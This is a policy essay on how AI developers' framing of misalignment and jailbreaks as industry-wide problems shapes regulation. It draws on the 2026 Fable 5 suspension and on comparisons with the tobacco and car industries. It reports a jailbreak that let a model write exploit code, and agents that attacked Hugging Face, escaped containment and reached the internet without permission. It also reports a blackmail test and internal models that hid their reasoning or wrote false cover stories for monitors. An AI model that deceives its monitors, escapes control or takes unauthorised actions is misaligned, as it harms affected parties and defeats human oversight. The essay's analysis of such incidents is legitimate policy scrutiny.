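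On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Accounts differ on whether they asked it to repair the model or withdraw it. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could produce the same results. Officials were "unmoved by Amodei's arguments", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

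In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published within hours of the order, Anthropic wrote that it suspected no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that it had found other public models could discover the same vulnerabilities. It added that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

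An administration official told Axios that this did not help because the government did not regard other models as national security threats, since none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The same weakness matters more in a model with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic replied that this particular weakness had exposed nothing dangerous.

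Anthropic's later tests support the company on that point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested could do the same, including five older Anthropic models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

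The comparison did not address the officials' practical question of what Anthropic would do about the jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic still thought it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but it had closed this particular gap in less than three weeks.

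### The part Anthropic's own warnings played

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, argues that no AI company has done more than Anthropic to warn the public or suffered more from its own warnings. Several reports support a version of this. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the administration, pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic had judged the model without safeguards too risky to release publicly. If a jailbreak could easily remove the safeguards, the public version would carry the same risk. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a policy expert says the administration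 will be tough on a company that leads the conversation on safety and then seems reluctant to address a concern.

But the warnings did not trigger the order, and officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to the same report, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one anonymous source for the suspicion that a China-linked group had used the model. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company.

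In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but News Times (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration's open hostility to Anthropic had driven the decision, according to CyberScoop. Most plausibly, Amazon's report triggered the order, and Anthropic's warnings made the danger easier to believe and gave officials a reason to single out the company.

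The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved on the day. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Sacks was relaying what he had heard from people inside and outside government, and the company's source had an obvious interest, so neither account deserves much confidence.

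Sacks's position in June is hard to reconcile with his October accusation. If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to frighten legislators, a jailbreak of its model should have worried him less. He could reply that he was holding the company to its own standard. By the end of June he was warning that restrictions on America's most advanced models risked undercutting the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

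### What the episode reveals about motive

Losing sales after speaking frankly is good evidence of a company's candour only if the company expected the loss. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that probably no model could be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it did not invent that argument for the dispute. But a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. Anthropic had little reason to expect that it would lose 18 days of sales by being frank about Mythos.

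Anthropic knew by July how disclosure could hurt it, but it still published its account of its own models' break-ins on 30 July, a month after the government had lifted the controls. This is the strongest evidence for candour in the episode, although OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier had made a search of Anthropic's records hard to avoid.

Rational Standard's opinion piece *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* predicts that companies will conclude from the suspension that they should build in private and publish nothing that others can use against them. But OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports that summer, which is evidence against a prediction this strong. Companies are more likely to share more with the executive branch and less with the public. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to new models and advance copies of its threat reports. According to the Center for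 AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations. Less public reporting would hurt legislators, who have taken most of their questions from public reports.

The evidence that companies speak this way out of caution is mostly timing. On the day it faced a penalty, Anthropic told the public that other models could do the same, and OpenAI wrote about "all current frontier LLMs" after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was being cautious or candid, because whether other models could do the same was relevant to whether the order made sense.

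Anthropic's later requests bear on influence. It wanted strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer, and it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same thing.

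Anthropic's argument of 12 June would thus become part of the standard. This is reasonable, because a developer prevents little harm by blocking what anyone can get elsewhere. But the score would fall as the industry's models improved, which could suit a company that helped write the standard, even if it acted in good faith. A jailbreak that counted as serious this year could count as minor once three competitors sold the same ability, although an attacker could do as much damage with it as before.

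A company that mainly wanted to advertise its model would hardly have told the public that the exposed abilities were ordinary. After spending the spring explaining that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, Anthropic had to explain that the jailbreak revealed nothing unique. The two statements are compatible, because the jailbreak reached only a small part of what the model could do. But officials issued the order about a day after Amazon alerted them, so they had little time to make that distinction.

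### Whom audiences hold responsible

A company's wording may affect its audience in ways the company did not intend. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied a comparable choice in television news in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). Participants in his experiments watched a short selection of news in which one story differed between groups. For example, some saw a story about poverty as a general problem, with national trends and statistics, while others saw one about a particular poor person. Participants then explained in their own words what caused the problem and who should deal with it.

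Viewers of the particular story tended to hold individuals responsible, while viewers of the general report tended to blame society and government. The effect was clear for poverty but largely absent for unemployment, which viewers blamed on society whichever story they had seen.

A company that responds to one break-in by describing a fault in all models replaces a particular story with a general one. If Iyengar's result carries over, legislators who hear this will blame the company less and expect more from government, which would increase the demand for regulation. A company that wants less blame but no new regulation would welcome only the first effect. The result may not carry over, because the individuals in Iyengar's stories were people such as the poor, not companies with billions of dollars, and his participants, unlike legislators, could not demand the logs.

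A newer study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), used three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total to test whether talk of general dangers distracts people from particular ones. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This is mildly reassuring about the public, but the study measured concern about kinds of harm, not whether people would excuse a company for a harm it had caused.

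Research on crises that spread through an industry helps explain why competitors care about each other's failures. In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006), Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found in experiments with consumers that a scandal is more likely to damage a competitor that resembles the brand at fault. Denying the problem helped a competitor if consumers already suspected it of having the same problem, but raised suspicion if they did not. Anthropic made something close to such a denial in July, when it contrasted its own incidents with OpenAI's, and a month later it had to withdraw part of the contrast.

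Competitors can also protect their shared reputation together. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King studied American chemical companies after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, a gas leak in India that killed thousands. They found that an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others, but less so after the industry set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. Yet in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Michael Lenox had found that members of the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. A common standard can therefore reassure investors without making its members safer. To judge whether the proposed jailbreak scale improves safety, it would be useful to know whether companies that adopt it then repair serious jailbreaks faster than companies that don't.

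### How the claim reaches legislators

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American rules. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described influence through academic research, and nine described information management. The industry-wide claim could work through agenda-setting and information management, because it directs attention to a scientific problem and lets the company choose which of its own results to mention.

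These experts mostly worried that companies would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others, which is a different kind of capture from the one Sacks alleged. Altman's opposition to prior approval in 2025 fits their fear better than it fits Sacks's charge. The 17 interviews can show which channels experts have noticed, but not how often companies use them or whether they succeed. By September 2026, the companies' calls for regulation had met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes as political intransigence in Washington.

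For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and others only described the organisation. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, and with both more than with the plain description. A well-told account of an industry's struggle with a hard problem might therefore hold their attention as well as a table of failure rates. But the study measured only interest in the material, so it doesn't show whether either kind of email would affect how legislators vote.

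None of these studies measured how the industry-wide claim affects legislators, but letters from Congress offer some indirect evidence. Six days after the suspension, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In one, they asked whether the worrying ability was unique to any developer and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask how the administration would consistently treat developers "with comparable capabilities" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They called the cause of the suspension a "narrow jailbreak finding", which is close to Anthropic's description.

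The argument failed with officials in June, but within a week members of both parties put it to the government as a question. They may have reached it independently, since their letter cited public reporting on how far the abilities of leading models overlap. Legislators did not raise it when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Casar and his colleagues asked instead about OpenAI's alerts, instructions and monitoring. Members seem more willing to compare developers when the government has punished one than when one has caused damage.

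Researchers could test this directly by giving legislative staff an account of an incident, with or without the statement that every developer's models have the fault. Half the copies of each version would also include the company's own failure rate. The researchers could then compare whom the staff blamed and what they wanted to ask the company next.

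## The tobacco comparison

For more than forty years, American cigarette makers told the public that the link between smoking and disease was an open question, and they called for more research. AI companies use similar words when they describe misalignment as an open problem. In 2006 a federal judge compared the cigarette makers' public statements with their internal records and found that they had committed fraud. Legislators can likewise compare an AI company's statements with what it knows, although they have seen far fewer of its records.

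### How the industry kept the question open

In 1953 scientists reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice. The presidents of five large cigarette companies met that year to plan a response, and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. They agreed that no company would present its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's, according to the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in the fraud case, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). In its planning memo, the firm ruled out any claim that a filter or a special tobacco made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

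On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. It reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, an archived note on the campaign. In the text, reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, the companies wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They promised to fund research through a new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a respected scientist and advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

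Hill & Knowlton ran the committee and housed it one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research and set up a second body, the Tobacco Institute, to speak for them. The D.C. Circuit, summarising the trial evidence, described "special projects" that these bodies funded to produce favourable results and find witnesses for lawsuits. Mooney's *Seven Days to Go* quotes a passage in which the trial judge, Gladys Kessler, wrote that the industry's lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to leave alone.

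The companies' position was easier to defend in 1954 than later. Judge Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that from 1953 until 1964, when the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking causes disease, scientists had not yet reached a consensus. But she also found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964. For example, the industry historian Kluger recounts that in November 1961 Philip Morris's research director told the company's research committee that his laboratory had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

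After 1964 the tobacco companies kept saying that whether smoking harms health was an open question. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product" because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute told the institute's president in 1972 that the industry had relied for nearly twenty years on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

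The tobacco companies' strategy had three steps. They called for more research, which sounded responsible and few people would oppose. They then funded the research jointly, so that they could influence which questions scientists asked and no company had to publish bad news about its own brand. Finally, they treated any remaining uncertainty as a reason to wait. Because research always leaves something uncertain, a legislator who accepted that reason in 1954 could have kept accepting it indefinitely.

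### The testimony of April 1994

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each answered that he believed it was not. The Surgeon General had concluded six years earlier that it was. Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written in 1963 that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. Within a month of the hearing, the New York Times reported on his memo, which was among thousands of pages leaked from the company.

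The Department of Justice investigated whether the tobacco executives had committed perjury but charged none of them. They had testified about what they believed, so a prosecutor would have had to prove that they believed something else. It would be just as hard to prosecute an AI executive for testifying that, in their opinion, nobody can prevent deception.

The government had more success with a civil lawsuit filed in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. The government listed 148 acts of mail and wire fraud. Judge Kessler set aside six of them because they consisted of testimony to Congress, and a First Amendment doctrine protects attempts to persuade legislators. The appeals judges upheld most of her ruling, which left the companies liable for what they had told consumers. They also held that the doctrine does not protect deliberate falsehoods, but they did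 not decide whether Kessler had been right to set aside the testimony to Congress.

### What the companies knew and said

The trial lasted nine months, with 84 witnesses in court and almost 14,000 exhibits. Kessler found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, and that they marketed to young people. She also found that they had misrepresented "light" cigarettes as less harmful and had suppressed documents and research. The companies' private statements often differed sharply from their public ones.

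| Subject | Inside the company | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Reynolds scientists called the presence of carcinogenic compounds "now well established" | 28 years later, Reynolds called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
| Addiction | A 1991 Reynolds research report: "We are basically in the nicotine business" | A Tobacco Institute vice president compared smokers to news junkies and chocoholics |
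| Light cigarettes | A 1978 British American Tobacco memo: most habitual smokers "compensate for changed delivery" by taking in more smoke | Companies promoted light brands as less harmful |

To find fraud, the court had to decide that particular people meant to deceive, which is hard to prove about a large company. The D.C. Circuit held that a court may infer this intent when company research establishes a fact, internal memos acknowledge it, and a senior official then publicly states the opposite, even if no memo can be traced to that official. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough. William Farone, a scientist who spent 18 years at Philip Morris, testified that he had never talked with a colleague there who denied that smoking caused disease. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations had warned its president that somebody might find that "we are making false or misleading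 statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

The government did not prove that the tobacco companies had deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous designs off the market. Their fraud consisted of what they said and hid. An AI company that leaves out an available safeguard may be negligent, but it would resemble the cigarette makers only if it also misled people about the omission.

Kessler's sanctions were mild. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the ruling a largely moral victory, because an appeals court had already barred her from making the companies give up their profits. She did forbid further deception, but exempted one manufacturer, Liggett, because it had broken with the other companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and helped the government's case.

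The comparison was possible only because the lawsuit forced the companies to hand over millions of documents, and some were still missing. In 2004 Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated an order to preserve records, and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

### Where the likeness fails

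Cigarette makers said that nobody had proved the harm, whereas AI companies say that the harm is real and that nobody has found a reliable fix. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to handle repairs, and it records plumbers' visits that never happened. A supplier who insists that nobody has proved this encourages the landlord to carry on as before. If the supplier says that all such agents invent visits and that nobody can prevent it, the landlord has a reason to lock the visit log or go back to answering the phone.

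AI companies have also published much of the evidence against themselves, whereas no cigarette company of the 1960s published a paper on the carcinogens in its own smoke. Anthropic ran the blackmail test and released the blackmail rates for its own and its rivals' models, and OpenAI reported the most damaging facts about the July 2026 hack.

AI companies have also not agreed to keep quiet about their differences. Altman told senators in 2023 that GPT-4 was safer than its rivals, and Anthropic contrasted its own break-ins with OpenAI's. The companies have strong commercial reasons to keep making such comparisons, which would make a pact like the one in 1953 hard to sustain. Still, a witness can produce some of the same effect without any agreement. Clark's sentence about blackmail, for example, made the major labs look alike.

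Joint research is a closer parallel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside work on AI safety. Companies have a legitimate reason to fund this research together, since safety findings are useful to everyone and no single company has much incentive to pay for them. The tobacco committee was a sham because its funders controlled the questions and results. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to limit outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to a single week of events is more worrying than the joint fund itself, even though the investigators reported freely on that week.

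The last step of the tobacco strategy, treating uncertainty as a reason to wait, has been rare in company testimony about misalignment. Amodei argued the opposite in 2023, saying that the difficulty of controlling AI might justify slowing it down. Altman came closer to the tobacco position in 2025 when he warned against standards "being set too early", but he was talking about regulation in general and did not mention misalignment.

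### What AI companies say inside and outside

An AI company that openly admits the general problem could still have a gap between what it knows privately and what it says publicly. The gap would be in the details: how often the failures happen, how serious they are, and whether staff think they can contain the next model. Three episodes in the autumn of 2026 suggested such a gap.

The most specific evidence is a remark by an OpenAI staff member, which Time reported and Senator Blumenthal quoted in his September letter to Altman. The staff member said the Hugging Face attack felt like a big warning shot from outside, "but internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". In July an OpenAI spokesperson had called the attack unprecedented. Both statements can be true if the earlier incidents were much smaller. OpenAI described several of them in its report of 26 August, including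 the forbidden internet access in May. On that reading, the gap between the spokesperson's statement and the disclosure was about five weeks, compared with four decades for the tobacco industry.

But OpenAI had not disclosed everything by then. Outside researchers, not the company, revealed its agents' posts on the German website. Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. Such a list is the obvious way to find out what the staff member meant by "related" and "a while", which a single anonymous remark cannot establish.

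In the same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher there and gave up his equity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he wrote on X on 8 September that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several Anthropic employees confirmed this under their own names. Evan Hubinger, for example, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" If Anthropic had been hiding that belief, its employees might have denied it or stayed silent.

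This is very different from what Farone described at Philip Morris, where supervisors tried to restrict any public admission that smokers of light cigarettes inhale more to compensate. Coxon was also making a forecast, which cannot contradict a company's public statements as plainly as a laboratory result can. Still, his warning is in tension with Anthropic's testimony. Clark told a House committee in June 2025 that "we can manage it at home", and his written answers that September did not mention misalignment. The company thus gave legislators a calmer account than its staff later gave the public. But the two accounts were fifteen months apart, and the models had become much more capable in that time.

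Dozens of members of Congress responded to Coxon's warning by calling for urgent action, but one senior Democrat told Axios anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. By contrast, people would have readily believed a cigarette executive who admitted that smoking was dangerous.

The most serious evidence of a gap concerns models the public has never used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.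 Employees disagreed about whether researchers could fix this, and some thought the companies should stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed what the employees had said about the tests. The companies' leaders also did not claim in public that all was well. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development across the industry, and Hubinger had written in September that development was "quickly becoming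 too fast for us to keep safe".

The public therefore knew about the general danger but not the test results. Companies normally don't publish a system card for a model they haven't released, so it can fail tests for months without any public record. Anonymous accounts are a poor substitute because readers cannot tell how many models failed, how often, or whether the sources ran the tests themselves or heard about them from colleagues.

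None of the three episodes fits the pattern of tobacco fraud that the D.C. Circuit described. There are signs of internal findings and acknowledgement, but no senior official is known to have publicly stated the opposite. The episodes do suggest omission. Three months after both companies left Casar's question about internally used models unanswered, employees were telling a reporter that such models were hard to contain. A company can admit a danger in general terms while withholding the figures a legislator would need to judge how large it is, and a legislator who has heard the admission may not think to ask for them.

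### When a demand for evidence becomes a reason to wait

The tobacco history figures directly in a dispute over how much evidence legislators should have before they regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence can delay rules that would produce that evidence. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". They also cite 17 academics, led by Rishi Bommasani, who had argued that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

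They argue first that developers decide what evidence to disclose and that some harms are much harder to measure than others. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about one can later help a plaintiff. Legislators who wait for evidence under these conditions may wait a long time, and they can conclude little about the risk from the lack of evidence.

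Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers go about it, as nutrition labels do. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think process rules are more useful the less anyone understands a risk, because these rules can make companies assess it and report what they find. They list 15 measures, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting incidents, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

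The same reasoning applies to misalignment. If, as the companies say, nobody can reliably prevent deception, a law that requires a model never to deceive may be premature. But the same problem is a good reason to require developers to count the deceptions they find, including those by unreleased models.

The best objection to Casper and colleagues' tobacco comparison is that requests for evidence are sometimes right, and the comparison makes even those look suspect. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Saccharin is a counterexample. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists later found that the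 tumours arose through a mechanism that does not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Those who had asked for more evidence were right, although the label had warned people for 23 years about a danger that did not exist.

Process rules can also be more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is plausible for a form that a company fills in once but less plausible for outside assessments that require deep access to a model and put security and trade secrets at risk. They answer objections about the burden by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this. That will not reassure anyone who fears, as Sacks does, that the largest companies favour rules they already meet.

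These objections narrow the argument more than they defeat it. Bommasani and his colleagues wanted strong evidence only for highly committal policies. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), written by many of the same academics, argued that policy should also help to generate evidence. Saccharin fits the distinction, since Congress postponed the ban but required a label and further study. The remaining disagreement is largely about which rules count as highly committal. It is plain that incident reports do not and that a ban on releasing any model that might deceive does. Compulsory outside testing before release could count or not, depending on whether a bad result would stop the release.

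The tobacco case also suggests a way to tell an honest request for evidence from a delaying tactic, which is to check whether the party asking already has the evidence. Cigarette makers asked for proof of harm while holding much of it themselves. A university researcher who asks for better data on misalignment has no comparable evidence to hide, but a frontier developer may already have the data in its logs. When a developer tells a committee that the science is too immature for a rule, the committee can ask what the company's unpublished tests have found.

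## The car industry comparison

Car makers argued about what anyone could do about the harms cars caused, and how soon. AI companies make a similar argument when they call misalignment an open problem. Unlike cigarette makers, who disputed that their product did harm, car makers could not deny that people died in crashes, and after years of resistance they also accepted that exhaust contributed to smog. They were wrong about crash safety, and they appear to have misled regulators about exhaust controls in the early 1960s. But they were largely right that they could not meet the deadline Congress set in 1970.

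### Crash safety

The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) quotes a 1961 speech by John Gordon, the president of General Motors. Gordon dismissed "amateur engineers" who thought cars could be "virtually foolproof and crashproof", called the idea "wholly unrealistic", and wanted to keep teaching drivers to avoid accidents. Ralph Nader, a lawyer who campaigned for safer cars, traced this attitude to national conferences in the 1920s. The participants had assumed that manufacturers already built cars about as well as existing technology allowed, so they blamed accidents on careless drivers.

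Yet Liberty Mutual, an insurer, had spent $250,000 over ten years developing safer car designs with an aeronautical laboratory. Its second prototype, from 1961, had 24 major safety features, including fail-safe brakes and a safer steering assembly.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. Car companies had long blamed drivers and roads for accidents, and the states, which then regulated car safety, had gone along with them, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, said safety devices had to remain optional until "a very high proportion of the customers" chose them, unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard (Cry Wolf Project, *GM president Frederic G. Donner, Testimony*).

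Time reported that Robert Kennedy, then a senator for New York, was upset that none of GM's top executives had seen a Cornell University study comparing GM's door hinges with other makers'. In the hearing transcript, he then compared the roughly $1.25 million GM spent on this kind of safety research with its profit of about $1.7 billion. The spending was about 0.07 percent of the profit, and Kennedy pointed out that 1 percent would have been $17 million. Donner replied that the $1.25 million covered only one facet of safety.

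Donner had a point, because such a ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety work. In 1972, Senator Thomas Eagleton put a similar calculation to Ernest Starkman, a GM vice president, assuming that Starkman's staff cost $28 million, a thousandth of GM's sales (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, 1972). But at least seven other vice presidents had staff working on emissions, and in 1971 alone GM had spent $182 million on the 1975 emission targets. A legislator who asks an AI company what share of its budget goes to safety should first settle which work counts.

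In March 1966 James Roche of GM admitted to Ribicoff's subcommittee that the company had hired detectives to follow Nader, and apologised. That September President Johnson signed a safety act that both houses had passed without an opposing vote. The act required the government to set standards for new cars, banned the sale of cars that failed them, and made companies tell owners about defects.

Carmakers did not have to invent much to comply with the early standards, which covered features such as safety belts, dual brakes and collapsible steering columns. In June 1965, the agency that buys cars for the federal government had listed 17 features it would require from the 1967 model year, and many of them later appeared in the standards. Carmakers could not make every crash harmless, but they could fit a better steering column. Similarly, an AI company that cannot align its models reliably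 can still have someone monitor them during dangerous tests.

The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, credits the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014, according to the Levin Center. Some of those lives would probably have been saved anyway, since deaths per mile driven had already fallen by more than half between 1940 and 1962.

### The joint research agreement

Exhaust was a harder problem. After research in California identified cars as a major source of smog, carmakers agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution controls without royalties and to work on them together through their trade association. That year, a Chrysler vice president said that companies could sometimes solve a problem faster by sharing knowledge when the public interest was at stake.

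Lawyers at the Department of Justice concluded that the agreement had slowed progress. Their confidential memorandum, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), recommended criminal charges. They argued that companies had little incentive to invent good devices, because they had to share them and no rival could get ahead of a company that did nothing. They also found evidence that the carmakers had agreed to publicise solutions only through their association and to install devices only on an agreed date.

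One such device was a simple valve for controlling crankcase fumes, which made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. Military vehicles already used the valve to keep out mud when GM discovered in 1959 that it also controlled these fumes. The carmakers put it on 1961 cars in California. They could have put it on 1962 models nationwide, but waited until the 1963 models, when officials were pressing them to act.

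The car makers' statements about exhaust controls are closer to today's claims about misalignment. In July 1963 Californian officials visiting Detroit heard that a solution to smog was probably seven to ten years away. California law would require exhaust controls on new cars once a state board had approved at least two devices, whoever made them. In March 1964 the car makers announced that they were aiming to fit controls to their 1967 models. Ford was privately preparing to be ready a year earlier, and an internal document recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". In June the board approved four devices from independent companies. By August the car makers had decided they could put their own systems on the 1966 models.

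The memorandum gives only the prosecutors' side, and the makers never answered it at a trial. The prosecutors also rejected one of the accusations, that the makers had boycotted the independent devices, partly because the makers' own systems worked at least as well. The grand jury investigation lasted 18 months and ended without an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970).

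The department filed a civil complaint in January 1969 instead, and that October the court approved a consent decree, a settlement that courts can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing. The decree barred them from exchanging confidential information about pollution devices, agreeing to delay installation, or restricting publicity about their research. It also barred joint statements to regulators about whether or when they could meet a standard, unless the regulator authorised one in writing. They could still share basic research on emissions and methods for testing devices.

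### What the case implies for joint safety research on AI

The decree bound only the companies that signed it, but its distinctions are useful for judging cooperation between AI developers. Sharing tests for deception, or research into why models deceive, is the kind of cooperation the decree still allowed car makers. Developers would be doing what the government accused the car makers of if they agreed that none of them would introduce a better monitoring system before the others were ready.

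Antitrust law has become friendlier to joint research since then. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm to competition. Partners who notify the government in advance and later lose an antitrust suit pay only for actual losses, rather than the usual triple damages. But the act does not generally cover agreements about how members market their products.

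An agreement between AI companies to slow development, which some of their leaders have favoured, would be legally riskier than joint research. The car makers allegedly agreed to delay a safeguard, whereas AI companies would be delaying the hazard itself. That difference matters morally but might not help in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A limit set by law would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

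Supporters of joint research can reply that safety findings are more useful when companies share them. This argument is a good one in the case of AI, because a fault in one developer's model often appears in others. But car makers made much the same argument in 1955, so it matters whether sharing also removes the reward for being first. Cleaner exhaust did little for the buyer, and the head of GM's fuels department wrote that only legislation offered any hope of a return on exhaust controls. AI companies have more reason to compete, because customers will pay for an agent that does not lie to them. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 shows that this incentive has limits.

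The decree's ban on joint statements about compliance is relevant to the industry-wide claim because when companies jointly call a standard impossible, a regulator cannot tell which of them is closest to meeting it. AI companies are free to make such statements, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Legislators can still ask each company separately what it could achieve and by when.

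### The deadline of 1970

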